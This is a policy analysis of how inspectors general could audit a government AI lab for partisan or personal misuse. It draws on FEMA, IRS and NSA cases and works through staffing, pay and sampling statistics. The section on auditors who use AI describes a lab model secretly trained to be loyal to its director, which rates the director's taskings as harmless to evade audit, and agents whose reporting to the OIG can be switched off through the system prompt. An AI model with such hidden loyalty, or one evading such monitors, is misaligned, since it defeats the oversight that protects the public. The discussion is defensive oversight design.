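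The offices most likely to oversee a lab differ greatly in size. In recent years Congress has given the Defense Department's IG roughly half a billion dollars a year, and the Energy Department's IG less than $100 million. Piper found in *Weakening the watchdogs* that Energy's OIG lost 23 percent of its staff in the administration's first year. The president's 2027 budget requested 6 percent less for Defense's OIG than it received in 2024, and 28 percent less for Justice's. The intelligence community's IG gives its headcount only in the classified version of its report. The public version, the *Semiannual Report* (2026), mentions "critical staffing challenges" among the office's lawyers and says that many candidates are waiting for security approval.

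Congress has not let OIG budgets fall on average since 2024, but staff numbers have fallen because an administration can offer buyouts and leave posts empty without asking Congress. The Energy OIG's staff losses are another argument against putting a lab in that department, despite its mild national security bar.

### What inspectors general have audited in AI so far

The intelligence community's IG made AI a subject for review as early as 2019, according to Federal Times' *Here's how a national intelligence watchdog is improving AI oversight* (2019). Several IGs have since reported on AI, but most of their public reports examine only lists and paperwork, not what anyone asked a model to do.

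The Treasury's separate IG for tax administration examined five uses of AI at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and found testing documents for only one, according to *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026). IRS managers said they had checked the data but had not made it a priority to record the checks. The IG interviewed managers and data scientists and recommended standard procedures, and the IRS agreed. This work was useful, but a system used to pick out a political opponent's tax return could still have passed if its testing file was complete. In a June report that came a little closer to examining the models' behaviour, the same IG told the IRS to develop a way to measure the accuracy of its debt-collection chatbots, according to *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says* (Glover, 2026).

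Other IGs have mostly looked for missing controls. The Agriculture Department's IG found that the department lacked the security and governance controls it was supposed to have over AI (FedManager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps*). The Energy Department's IG warned in December 2025 that there was no department-wide framework for governing AI, MeriTalk reported. The Justice Department's IG checked whether the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration had carried out 15 provisions on AI and related matters in a defense law. Ten of them depended on action by the Director of National Intelligence. Of the other five, the Drug Enforcement Administration had completed four and the FBI three.

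In a June 2026 memorandum, *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations*, the inspector general of the Defense Department (which now also calls itself the Department of War) began checking on unfinished recommendations from five earlier evaluations. Two of those evaluations are classified, including one on Maven, an AI system the military uses in choosing targets. Auditors may have examined how analysts used Maven, but outsiders cannot tell. The Defense Department and National Security Agency (NSA) inspectors general also announced a joint evaluation of the NSA's AI in signals intelligence. Defense Daily reported that their stated aim was to compare that AI with official guidance.

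The Veterans Affairs IG came closest to examining how staff use AI. Its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) covers two general-purpose chatbots that the department gives its staff. The reviewers found 135 prompts that employees had chosen to share with colleagues in an application, and classified 79 as clinical: 56 for writing notes, 17 for summaries and 6 for other purposes. The department could not measure how much its clinicians used the chatbots or identify patient records that a chatbot had helped to write. The reviewers also searched a safety database that receives about 180,000 reports a year and found no mention of AI.

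So even the best example depended on volunteers, and an appointee who had asked a model for damaging information about a senator would not upload the prompt for others to reuse. The review did lead Veterans Affairs to agree to write rules for clinical use of the chatbots, with a target date of April 2027.

IGs concentrate on paperwork partly because auditors compare what an agency does with what the rules require, and the White House's 2025 AI rules require impact assessments, testing and monitoring. Hardly any federal rules cover what an employee may ask a model. If the law creating a lab banned partisan and personal use and required a record of the task for every use, auditors could check those records against the ban.

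Another weakness of lists is that the agency writes them. IRS officials told GAO they were using several AI tools to help build criminal cases, but none of those tools was in the agency's AI inventory.

### The team a lab audit would need

In 2026 two outside researchers spent three weeks with deep access reviewing one company's monitoring of its own AI agents, and they found gaps. The review took about six person-weeks for a single control, at a company that had invited them in. An IG would have to cover the task log, training records, access lists and computing-time accounts every year, possibly with the lab resisting.

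No IG has built such a team, so the following figures are only estimates. They assume a lab that logs 4 million tasks a month on three networks, one open and two secret, and they exclude the hours reviewers would spend reading flagged tasks.

| Staff | Number | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Log engineers | 7 | Two for each network and a lead; run the OIG's copy and check it against the hourly links |
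| Machine-learning staff | 5 | Examine fine-tuning records and model versions; account for chip-hours |
| Auditors | 6 | Draw samples and document the evidence to GAO's standards |
| Investigators | 6 | Three pairs for interviews |
| Lawyers | 3 | Access disputes, privilege claims and referrals to prosecutors |
| Security and records officers | 2 | Clearances, secure rooms and custody of evidence |
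| Head of the unit | 1 | Answers to the IG |

At $300,000 each, including benefits and secure office space, these 30 people would cost $9 million a year. Computers and contracts would add $3 million, for a total of $12 million. Defense's OIG could probably find that much, but it would be more than a tenth of the entire budget of Energy's OIG.

Access takes money as well as legal authority. The law gives the intelligence community's IG "direct access" to whatever information the work requires, but the IG's office has no technical means to reach most records outside the Director of National Intelligence's own office. It often has to ask the agency component that holds the records, which may be "led by subjects of the very activity necessitating access". The office's remedy is secure systems and connections, which someone has to design, install and pay for. At a new lab, these would cost far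 less if the engineers included them in the original design.

Nearly everyone on the team would need a high-level clearance, which can take many months to get. If the IG started hiring on the day the lab opened, its machine-learning staff might arrive a year after the first fine-tuning job.

### Pay

The main federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000 a year. Frontier labs pay experienced researchers well above that in salary alone, and stock can bring the total to several times as much. The Office of Personnel Management can approve higher pay for a few critical posts, but its director is a presidential appointee, so an administration could turn down the IG's requests.

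Congress would almost certainly have to exempt the lab's researchers from the ordinary federal pay scale, or let a contractor employ them, as at most of the national laboratories. It should give the IG's technical staff the same exemption. Otherwise the lab could hire away any auditor who became good at the job. An audit needs only a dozen or so engineers, and some people would accept lower pay out of public duty, but it would be unwise to depend on finding enough of them.

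Few candidates have experience of both AI and internal audit, as Schuett (2023) notes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, and money would not remove that shortage. Schuett suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing. For log engineering, an IG would probably find it easier to train engineers in auditing, since much of the work is ordinary data engineering. Engineers who have never testified would still have to learn how to preserve evidence so that it withstands a defence lawyer's challenge.

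### Borrowing staff and hiring outside evaluators

Borrowing staff is quicker than hiring. The intelligence community's IG already relies partly on detailees, employees on loan from other agencies. In the six months to March 2026, it arranged badges for 41 people from partner agencies so they could work on joint oversight. The national laboratories and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation have people who understand large models.

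A detailee will return to an agency whose head serves the same president, though, which may affect how hard they press a White House aide. Agencies also have fewer people to lend. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) reports that nearly 378,000 federal employees left in 2025, while agencies hired about 127,000. An IG with money could recruit from those who left, since some of them must have technical skills and a recent clearance.

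Independent research organisations have the strongest technical skills. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), which considers how to improve the safety of a single government-run project to build human-level AI, names METR, Redwood Research and FAR AI as sources of expertise. The IG Act lets an IG hire such groups by contract, within the funds Congress has provided. They would be well suited to testing whether someone had tampered with a model, but a poor choice for reading officials' task records, because most of their staff lack clearances and the records would contain a great deal of private information. Some evaluate models for the companies that would supply the lab, so the IG would have to ask about those contracts.

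### An audit unit inside the lab

Schuett argues that AI companies need an internal audit function, a team that checks whether the company's risk controls work and reports to the board of directors rather than to managers. Because a board meets part-time and hears mostly what executives choose to tell it, internal auditors give it a second source of information. Schuett acknowledges that the auditors would slow decisions down and that senior managers often find informal ways to influence them.

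Hastings-Woodhouse applies the idea to a government project. The paper describes IGs and GAO as a useful foundation but doubts that either has the deep technical expertise to test the project's risk management. It recommends a specialised audit team, perhaps under a special inspector general like those Congress created for Afghanistan's reconstruction and the 2008 bank bailout. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage of a model's development.

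Both proposals mainly concern dangerous models, and Hastings-Woodhouse expressly leaves the concentration of power out of scope. The argument about expertise applies equally to partisan use, but the argument about structure applies less well because a federal agency usually has no board. Internal auditors who reported to a presidentially appointed director would be reporting to a possible suspect. Schuett also cites research that associates internal audit with better fraud prevention in companies. But a company's owners normally want to catch fraud, while an administration may not want to discover that the lab is helping its campaign.

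Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board for the project, modelled partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, where no more than three of the five members may belong to one party. An audit unit that reported to such a board would be much harder for one party to control. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to stick to technical safety as far as possible, so Congress would have to add misuse to the board's duties.

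An internal unit would be most useful for daily work, such as investigating a broken link in the log the day it appears. The IG could then audit the unit and repeat a sample of its checks. The IG should not depend on the unit for records, since a director could cut its staff or abolish it in a reorganisation. If the lab is large, it seems better to place the 30 people under a special inspector general, because a department's IG oversees many other programs and might reassign them after a scandal in one of those.

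### Tying the budget to the lab's

Congress could set the audit budget as a share of the lab's budget, as it did for some departments' IGs in the 2021 infrastructure law. If an administration expanded the lab, audit funding would then grow too, and the IG would not have to ask the people it audits for money each year.

The share is hard to set. At a lab that spent $2 billion a year, 0.5 percent would give the IG $10 million, a little less than the estimate above. In its first year the same lab might spend only $400 million, which would give the IG $2 million, enough for six or seven people, while the lab was still deciding how to keep records. If the lab later grew to $10 billion, mostly for chips, the IG would receive $50 million, although the audit would not be five times harder. The work depends more on the number of users, networks and model versions than on the cost of the hardware.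 A minimum of $12 million from the first day, plus a small share of any spending above $2 billion, would fit the work better.

The money also needs protection after Congress approves it. The White House could hold it back, as it did with CIGIE's funds in 2025, or leave the posts unfilled. Congress could set a minimum number of staff as well as a minimum budget, and let the IG hire without permission from the department's personnel office. It could also make the money available for several years, so that a shutdown is less likely to interrupt an audit. The shutdown paused the Veterans Affairs IG's review of chatbots from October 20 to November 12, 2025, and a similar gap at an AI lab could fall in the weeks around an election.

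### Auditors who use AI themselves

Some of the work would take more people than an audit could afford. A month's 4 million task records, at 50 kilobytes each, contain about 50 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models process. A model could read all of them for $50,000, at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. People who spent one minute on each record would need about 67,000 hours, or more than 400 staff working full time for a month.

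IGs have already started to use AI on a smaller scale. VA OIG's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategies* (2025) describes tools that transcribe and summarise interviews, and an internal chatbot, then in development, for finding rules and directives. Staff test new tools on public data before using them on the department's data, and the office has shared its guidance with other OIGs. In September, Graham (2026) reported in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* that the office was using Microsoft's Copilot Chat to go through transcripts, documents and questionnaires for its inspections.

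The Veterans Affairs reviewers used Copilot Chat to help analyse their evidence, even though it was one of the two chatbots they were reviewing. They disclosed this, used prompts that colleagues had checked, compared the output with the source material and cited only the originals. They also said that AI was never the principal basis for a decision. This seems acceptable for a review of patient safety, since Copilot had no stake in the findings.

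The checking may still have missed omissions, because an inspector who compares each sentence of a summary with the transcript will catch an invented statement but could easily overlook a missing one. VA OIG cites a study of AI-written clinical notes in which the model invented 1.5 percent of its content and left out 3.5 percent of the relevant sentences. In an investigation, the missing sentence might be the one in which a witness names the aide who called.

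An OIG at an AI lab would make a serious mistake by using the lab's own model for an audit, even though that model might be the strongest available and would already run on the secret networks. The lab's staff could change the model's system prompt or read the auditors' questions. If someone had trained the model to be secretly loyal to the director, it could rate the director's taskings as harmless, and nobody at the OIG would read them. The OIG could test the model by planting 50 invented partisan taskings among the records and counting how many it flagged. But a model that protected only the director would still score well unless some of the invented taskings involved the director.

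The OIG would do better to run a model from another developer on its own machines and keep a cryptographic hash of the weights, so it could later show that nobody had changed them. The model need not be the newest, because sorting records is easier than the work the lab does. If that developer also supplied the lab, the OIG could run a second model from an unconnected company and have staff read the records the two models disagreed on, plus a random sample of those both had passed. Records could not leave the secret networks, so the OIG would need its own machines on each network and someone cleared to maintain them.

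## Learning from audits that looked for partisan or personal misuse

IGs have looked for political bias and personal misuse before, in agencies whose records were much simpler than an AI lab's. They have audited disaster relief crews who skipped the homes of Trump supporters, examined how the tax authority singled out political groups, and investigated intelligence staff who spied on their partners. These cases show roughly what an IG can prove from records and how often someone had to report the problem first.

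### The homes that FEMA crews skipped

Hurricanes Helene and Milton hit Florida within two weeks of each other in autumn 2024. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of Homeland Security, sent crews door to door to find people who could apply for aid. In October a crew leader in Highlands County, Marn'i Washington, told her crew, aloud and in a group chat, to "avoid homes advertising Trump".

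The department's OIG published its audit in August 2026. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FEMA crew broke law by skipping homes with Trump signs*, the auditors counted 744,288 homes and other places that crews canvassed after the two storms. The crews made no contact at 555,374 of them, about three-quarters, for reasons such as private property signs or safety concerns. The auditors found that Washington's crew had skipped 11 homes because of Trump signs. They concluded that the crew had violated FEMA policy and the Hatch Act, which bars federal employees from using their positions for partisan political activity.

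The auditors could identify the 11 homes only because the workers had written down why they skipped them. Wheeler explains in *Daily Wire Bombshell Leads To Report Finding FEMA Illegally Skipped Trump Supporters’* that the workers logged the homes under ordinary categories such as "Private Property" and "Not Able to Access Property". Anyone counting only the categories would have seen 11 more unreachable homes among half a million. But FEMA's app also had a notes field, and all 11 notes gave Trump's name as part of the reason, including one that read "Trump sign no entry per leadership".

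The auditors could compare the notes with FEMA's policy, which let crews skip a home after a hostile encounter, or because of no-trespassing signs, hazardous debris or purple paint marking the land as off limits. The policy did not list campaign signs as a reason. Washington later said that some survivors had threatened FEMA staff, and that her team avoided only homes with a Trump sign and some other sign of hostility, such as a threat to shoot trespassers. A one-line note may leave out some of what a worker saw at the door, so it cannot fully rule out her account, but a worker who had seen a threat to shoot would probably have mentioned it.

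The auditors also knew where to look. Several workers had already complained, and The Daily Wire's *FEMA Official Ordered Relief Workers To Skip Houses With Trump Signs* had quoted a whistleblower's complaint in November 2024. FEMA fired Washington and referred the matter to the OIG and to the Office of Special Counsel, a separate agency that enforces the Hatch Act. The special counsel's staff investigated a Hatch Act complaint and confirmed that she had repeatedly given the order, according to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Files Hatch Act Complaint Seeking Discipline Against FEMA Employee* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reported that they found at least five employees had followed it.

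The OIG confirmed, 18 months later, what another agency had already established. It added an explanation of why FEMA's managers had not noticed. FEMA did not require crews to say why they skipped a home, or crew leaders to check the records. The auditors interviewed 18 randomly chosen crew members, and 11 said they had never had Hatch Act training. The auditors also said FEMA could have discovered the problem sooner because the workers had written the reason down, according to Government Executive's *DHS watchdog says Noem-era policy hampered probe into FEMA employees skipping homes*.

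### Why the wider question went unanswered

The 11 homes are a minimum. According to Wheeler, the auditors reviewed thousands of canvassing records, which may be a small part of the total. If a worker skipped a home for political reasons and left the notes blank, the record would also look the same as one for a home the worker could not reach. Deanne Criswell, who ran FEMA at the time, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that 11 homes out of more than 744,000 visits reinforced her confidence that the incident was isolated. But the auditors said they could not determine whether crews had skipped homes for improper reasons during other disasters.

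In March 2025 the auditors asked FEMA for its records of contacts with survivors, and FEMA delayed. In September the contractor that supported the records system shut it down because Noem, then the Secretary of Homeland Security, had not acted on FEMA's request to renew the contract. Noem had required her own approval for all spending above $100,000, and the Senate Homeland Security Committee minority staff listed 29 such requests that she had approved late or that were still waiting that month. FEMA told the auditors that it would need a new contract to restore the data.

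Criswell assured Congress in November 2024 that "all of our records are preserved", a statement the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2024) quoted in a letter to the IG. The records may have been preserved, but auditors cannot use them without a working system that can open them.

The lapse looks more like neglect than concealment, because Noem had strong political reasons to want an audit of FEMA's conduct under President Biden to succeed. An IG at an AI lab could lose evidence just as easily if a contractor hosted the task records and the lab stopped paying. The OIG's own nightly copy would prevent that if OIG staff could read it without the contractor's software.

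### The Privacy Office's broader finding

The DHS Privacy Office did reach a conclusion about other disasters. It reported that FEMA had violated the Privacy Act of 1974 by recording people's political beliefs and using them to make unfair decisions, and that this went back to Hurricane Ida in 2021. The report cited notes that FEMA employees had taken about households with Trump yard signs, according to E&E News' *Noem*. Washington Examiner's *FEMA under Biden politically discriminated against Americans* describes a map of instances in eight states. According to The Post Millennial's *Biden-era FEMA workers felt unsafe at Trump supporters' homes*, the department said that at least 20 homes had missed their initial assistance for Hurricane Milton. That is nearly twice the number the IG found.

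The gap comes partly from the Privacy Office's question, which was whether FEMA had collected information about political expression. The Act restricts this whether or not it affects anybody's aid, so a worker who noted a Trump sign and then knocked on the door would still have collected restricted information. The office did find that some canvassers treated political opinions as a sign of danger and stayed away. An October article in The Washington Times (2025) reported that canvassers avoided homes with pro-gun signs more often than homes with Trump signs, and that somebody else eventually visited the avoided homes.

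Both sides of this dispute had a stake in it. The Privacy Office answered to Noem, who announced its findings as proof that the previous administration had withheld aid because of people's beliefs. A senior FEMA official told KION, a California television station, that the review's leader seemed to have decided beforehand that the agency deserved severe punishment. Criswell was defending her own record. FEMA (2024) had blamed a single employee, Washington, within weeks of the events, and its later internal review found that only her crew was involved. According to *DHS probe* (Ozimek, 2025), Washington said that she was a scapegoat and that avoiding such homes "was the culture". The notes make it fairly clear that workers in several disasters recorded political signs. It is still unknown how many people went without help because of the signs, even for a few days.

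The Privacy Office's August 2025 report drew on FEMA's canvassing software and covered four years. The IG had asked for FEMA's records in March and was still waiting when the system closed in September. The Privacy Office, which is under the Secretary's control, therefore appears to have read much the same records that the independent IG could not get.

To prevent this from happening again, the Privacy Office recommended that FEMA replace the free-text notes with a fixed list of choices. This would keep people's politics out of a government database, but it would also have hidden all 11 skipped homes, because the categories the workers chose looked innocent. A lab could face the same choice over the purpose field in its task records. It would do better to keep the field and let only a few people read it.

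### How the IRS chose political groups for review

The audit of the IRS examined how staff screened groups applying for tax-exempt status for excessive political campaigning. The screening was legitimate, because charities may not intervene in political campaigns at all, and "social welfare" organizations may do so only if campaigning is not their primary activity. In 2012, members of Congress and several applicants alleged that staff were unfairly singling out particular groups.

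The Treasury's IG for tax administration (TIGTA) confirmed the allegation. TIGTA (2013) found that from 2010 staff had sent applications to a team of specialists if the organization's name included "Tea Party", "Patriots" or "9/12", labels common among conservative activists. By June 2011 they were also looking for certain policy positions, such as concern about government debt, and for criticism of how the country was run. TIGTA said staff should have looked at what the groups did instead.

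The auditors could not learn much from the flagged applications alone. They also needed to know what staff had let through, so they drew samples from the unflagged ones.

| Applications | Total | Reviewed | Sorted wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved with little or no further information | 2,051 | 94 | 2 should have gone to the specialists (an estimated 44 in all) |
| Needed more information but did not go to the specialists | 2,459 | 237 of a sample of 244 | 14 should have gone to them (an estimated 141 in all) |
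| Sent to the specialists as possible political cases | 298 | 296 with complete files | 91 had no sign of significant campaigning |

Only about a third of the flagged cases had one of the three names, which an IRS director cited as evidence that the selection was not biased. But in the samples, which covered social welfare organizations, the IRS had sent every application with one of those names to the specialists, and had not sent some others that showed signs of significant campaigning. The flagged cases still open in December 2012 had been waiting 574 days on average, while other cases that needed more information took an average of 238 days.

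TIGTA blamed poor management and did not find a partisan plot. The officials it asked all said that nobody outside the IRS had influenced the criteria, and staff said that "Tea Party" was their shorthand for any political case. TIGTA had little evidence beyond these statements, because the files did not record why staff had chosen a particular application. It recommended that the IRS record the reasons, but the IRS agreed only to study whether it could do so without slowing its work.

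### What the first IRS audit did not ask

TIGTA's 2013 audit began with complaints, mostly from conservative groups, and the auditors examined the criteria the IRS said it used for political cases. They also asked for all documents about how the IRS handled the rise in applications from political advocacy groups. The IRS did not hand over some 2010 training materials that told staff to look for other terms, including "Progressive". Those materials came out at a congressional hearing after TIGTA published the audit.

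TIGTA's *Review of Selected Criteria Used to Identify Tax-Exempt Applications for Review* (2017) returned to the subject. TIGTA counted 259 criteria that the IRS might have used between 2004 and 2013, most about matters such as fraud or links to terrorism, and examined 17 of them. Congressional staff of both parties had suggested 11, the IRS one, and five came from the missing training materials. The 17 included "Occupy", "Green Energy" and "Border Patrol", as well as successors to ACORN, a disbanded community organizing group.

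By then the evidence was poor. For 16 of the 17 criteria, the IRS had no list of the cases that staff had selected. The auditors had to search the case system for organizations whose names contained the terms, which would miss any group that staff had chosen for its activities. They requested 927 files and the IRS found 918. Of these, 146 were political cases that staff had handled while a criterion was in use. The auditors could confirm that staff had used the criterion in 83 of those cases, but not in the other 63.

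The auditors also could not interview IRS officials until the Justice Department finished its own investigation in October 2015. They then asked to interview 21 former employees, and three agreed. An IG who referred a suspected crime at an AI lab to prosecutors might have to pause the related audit for years, so it would be wise to complete the main interviews first, if the law allows the referral to wait.

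TIGTA declined to judge whether any of the 17 criteria was appropriate. It established that the IRS had also used left-leaning terms, but that does not mean staff treated the two sides equally. "Progressive" accounted for 61 of the 146 cases, and the IRS finished 53 of those within a year. In a 2012 internal email, IRS staff judged from names alone that about three-quarters of 199 flagged social welfare organizations leaned conservative and fewer than 10 leaned liberal. A bipartisan Senate investigation reached a similar view in 2015. This comparison is incomplete because neither audit measured the political leanings of all the applicants. If conservative groups had filed most of the applications from political organizations in those years, three-quarters might be close to their share of those applications.

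An IG at an AI lab could easily repeat the 2013 mistake. If a senator complained that the lab's models were collecting information about her, the IG might search the task records for her name, find 40 tasks and report them accurately, without ever learning that the same office had run 45 on a senator from the other party. The public would hear about the 40, and a second audit several years later would probably not correct the impression of one-sided targeting. The IG should run the same search on comparable politicians of both parties from the start, and should ask for every standing instruction that mentions a political group, including drafts and training slides, not only the ones the lab says it used.

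### Twelve cases at the National Security Agency

Personal misuse is easier to recognize than partisan misuse, because an intelligence analyst seldom has an official reason to read a partner's messages. In a September 2013 reply to Senator Grassley, the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) described 12 substantiated cases since the start of 2003 in which employees had deliberately misused the agency's systems for intercepting communications. At least eight involved a current or former spouse or partner. One employee found a foreign telephone number in her husband's phone and had the system collect calls on it because she suspected that he was unfaithful. The agency recorded her husband as a result.

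The letter describes how most of the cases came to light.

| How the misuse came to light | Cases | Time until discovery, where known |
|---|---|---|
| The employee disclosed it, or it emerged in a polygraph (lie detector) examination | 5 | From the same year to seven years |
| Somebody reviewed the query logs | 4 | Four days in one case, the same year in the others |
| Another person reported it | 1 | About five years after it began |
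| A compliance office reported it | 1 | The following year at the latest |
| Not stated | 1 | Not stated |

The log reviews were much faster. On his first day of access in 2005, a serviceman searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend, and a reviewer noticed within four days. She was American, and analysts needed special authority to search for Americans, so the reviewer could see the violation without knowing about the relationship. Log reviews also caught an analyst who had searched for information about a target's relative in the United States. By contrast, most of the searches on foreign boyfriends and girlfriends came out through disclosure or a polygraph, because their numbers look like any other foreign numbers in a log.

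A partisan tasking would often have the same advantage. If the lab allowed its users to research members of Congress for ordinary legislative work, a hostile search would be one among many proper ones. Confessions would probably reveal less misuse than they did at the NSA, where several of the employees admitted to embarrassing conduct because they were about to take a polygraph or were already being questioned. An aide who thinks it right to help the president win has less to be embarrassed about, and may never face a polygraph or questioning.

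The letter covers only the 12 cases the agency knew about and does not give the number of searches that staff made in those years, so nobody can calculate a rate of misuse from it. Discipline was also weak, since seven of the nine civilians retired or resigned before the agency could punish them, and the letter mentions no prosecutions.

An FBI search came closer to partisan use. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises some intelligence collection, described it in an opinion that became public in May 2023. An analyst had searched intercepted communications for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and said that the campaign was a target of foreign influence. Justice Department lawyers checked the search and found that only eight of the terms had strong enough ties to foreign influence to satisfy the rules. This doesn't prove that the analyst wanted to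 hurt the campaign. But the lawyers could test the stated reason against each name because it was specific, which they couldn't have done with a reason like "official business."

### What a lab would need to copy

The clarity of the rule made a large difference in these cases. FEMA's list of reasons for skipping a home was short, so the auditors could say that a campaign sign was not among them. Tax regulations let social welfare organizations campaign if it was not their "primary activity", but never explained how to measure that. When IRS officials disputed TIGTA's view of the 91 applications, TIGTA had no clear standard to settle the argument. A law that only banned "partisan use" of a lab's models would probably lead to the same argument over every doubtful task. Adding narrower rules would help, such as requiring users to get written approval before asking a model to gather information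 about a declared candidate. An auditor can check whether the approval exists without judging the user's motives.

The records also have to connect each action to a person. FEMA's auditors could trace the 11 homes to one crew, and the NSA's logs recorded whose account had made a search. At the IRS, auditors found the criteria but often could not tell which ones staff had applied to a given file.

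The value of written reasons depends on how candid their writers are. The FEMA workers were frank, perhaps because they thought the order was legitimate or wanted it on record that the decision was not theirs. Users at an AI lab would soon learn that the OIG read the purpose field, and could disguise their reasons. The instructions they gave an agent would be harder to disguise, since an agent that isn't told to look for damaging material is less likely to find it.

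Complaints are the hardest thing for a lab to copy. At FEMA, Washington needed several people to carry out her order, and some of them objected and kept the messages. An appointee who gave the same order to 50 AI agents would not need anyone's cooperation, and the agents would not report it to the press. A lab could set up its agents to send doubtful requests to the OIG, but whoever controlled the system prompt could turn that off. The OIG would then have to find the misuse in the task records without a tip, as the NSA's log reviewers did in four of the 12 cases.

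## Searching the task records for partisan or personal use

An OIG with its own copy of the lab's task records could look for misuse without waiting for a complaint. Its auditors would need a way to find, among millions of records, those most likely to show misuse, and tests they could apply to each one.

### Tests for a single task

Regulations under the Hatch Act define political activity as activity directed at the success or failure of a party, a candidate or a partisan group. Federal ethics rules bar employees from using public office for private gain. Both standards depend on why the employee acted, and task records rarely include a candid account of that. But auditors can check four things that a good record contains.

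| Test | Where the auditor looks | Sign of misuse | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits? | Where the output went | A campaign, a party committee or a private email account | The employee sent it home to work on it |
| Is there an official purpose? | The project named in the record, and whether it existed before the task | No project, or a reason that does not fit the files the model opened | The user pasted in an old reason |
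| Did the office do the same work on opponents? | The office's other tasks on comparable people | Many searches on one party's senators and none on the other's | The committee chairs the office deals with all belong to one party |
| Who is the target? | Names in the prompt, files and output | A candidate, donor or critic, or a private person with a tie to the user | The senator wrote a bill that the office is working on |

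Sending a task's output to a campaign is close to conclusive evidence of partisan use. The other signs are weak alone, since almost everything an administration does well benefits its party. A workable rule would be to have a person read any task whose output went to a campaign and any task that shows two of the other signs.

When the target is a private person, auditors can compare a user's requests with that user's normal work. A claims officer might open 300 files a month in the order the claims arrived. If she then asks a model about her neighbour's claim, which nobody has assigned to her, the auditor has reason to ask why.

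Many agencies let staff make limited personal use of office computers, so an auditor should not spend time on harmless requests, such as asking for a recipe. The IG could limit the search to personal use in which staff drew on government data about other people, earned money or pursued a grievance.

### What a random sample can and cannot find

Auditors often start with a random sample, which works well when errors are common but can easily miss rare ones. The FEMA audit found that crews had skipped 11 homes for political reasons among the 744,288 they canvassed. If those 11 were the only ones, a random sample of 1,000 records would have had about a 1.5 percent chance of including even one of them (1 − (1 − 1,000/744,288)^11).

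If the auditors read a share *f* of the records, the chance of missing all 11 is (1 − *f*)<sup>11</sup>. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one skipped home, that must equal 0.05. The eleventh root of 0.05 is about 0.762, so *f* is about 0.238. The auditors would have to read 24 percent of the records, or some 177,000. At a minute each, that would take nearly 3,000 hours.

Sampling users instead of tasks doesn't help much. If one person among 5,000 is misusing the models, an auditor who picks 250 people and reads everything they did has a 5 percent chance of picking that person.

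A random sample can still set an upper limit on misuse. If 1,000 random tasks contain none, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 0.3 percent, because at that rate a clean sample would turn up only one time in 20. Among a million tasks, however, a rate just under that limit would mean nearly 3,000 cases of misuse, so a clean sample of 1,000 is weak evidence that none occurred.

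### Base rates and reviewers' hours

The alternative is an automated screen that examines every task and passes the suspicious ones to a person. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a lab handles a million tasks in a month, of which 20 are misuse. The base rate, or share of tasks that are misuse, is therefore 0.002 percent. Suppose also that the screen catches 90 percent of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the innocent tasks.

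The screen would catch 18 of the 20 cases. It would also flag 0.1 percent of the other 999,980 tasks, or about 1,000, so reviewers would receive 1,018 flags. At 15 minutes each, they would need about 255 hours. Although the screen would correctly clear 99.9 percent of innocent tasks, only one flag in 57 would be a real case, because innocent tasks outnumber improper ones by about 50,000 to 1.

| False-alarm rate | Flags | Real cases among them | Reviewer hours | Share of flags that are real |
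|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 118 | 18 | 30 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1,018 | 18 | 255 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 10,018 | 18 | 2,505 | 0.2% |

Raising the catch rate from 90 to 100 percent would find two more cases, while raising the false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 1 percent would take more than 2,000 extra hours. An IG buying or building a screen should therefore ask first about the false-alarm rate, which sellers don't usually advertise.

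The lab in the earlier staffing estimate logs 4 million tasks a month. At a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate, its reviewers would need about 1,000 hours a month to check the false alarms, which is full-time work for six or seven people. At 1 percent, the lab would need more than 60 reviewers, twice the size of the whole audit unit.

Grouping the flags by user would save many of those hours, because people who misuse a system often do it more than once. Suppose the million tasks come from 5,000 users with 200 tasks each. At a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate, an innocent user gets an average of 0.2 flags a month, and about one in 900 gets three or more. Reviewers who looked only at users with at least three flags would have about six innocent people to check. If the screen caught only half of improper tasks, someone with eight of them would still get at least three flags about 86 percent of the time.

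False alarms would cluster in certain jobs. Staff who deal with Congress routinely mention politicians and would be on the list every month, so reviewers should compare them with colleagues in the same job. This method would also miss someone who misused a model only once, so reviewers should use it to decide which flags to check first, not to discard single flags.

### Keyword search

Searching for names takes the least effort of any method, and anyone can check how it works. The auditor lists candidates, members of Congress, parties and campaign committees, then searches the prompts, file names and outputs for them. Some false alarms are easy to predict. For example, a search for Senator Tom Cotton's surname would return the Agriculture Department's tasks about the crop. Missed cases are harder to find, because a user can write "the incumbent" or give an agent a taxpayer number instead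 of a name.

The search terms also determine what the auditor counts. In the Homeland Security review of FEMA's canvassing notes, only a few of the entries that investigators flagged as political mentioned Trump or Biden. Most recorded gun signs, which workers often noted for safety, according to KION's sources. An IG should therefore publish the search terms with the results.

### AI classifiers

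A classifier is a program that sorts records into categories. Here it would be a language model that answers a fixed question about each task. Nobody appears to have published error rates for a classifier that looks for partisan misuse of a government's models. The nearest evidence comes from AI models that judge political neutrality.

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, tested a judge that their company, Forum AI, built from interviews with experts. It reached an F1 of 0.86 against the experts' agreed verdicts on 159 examples. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a classifier finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms. The judge scored 0.79 on whether a biased answer leaned left or right. The experts agreed only moderately on that question, and their agreement fell just short of the minimum the company set for reliable labels.

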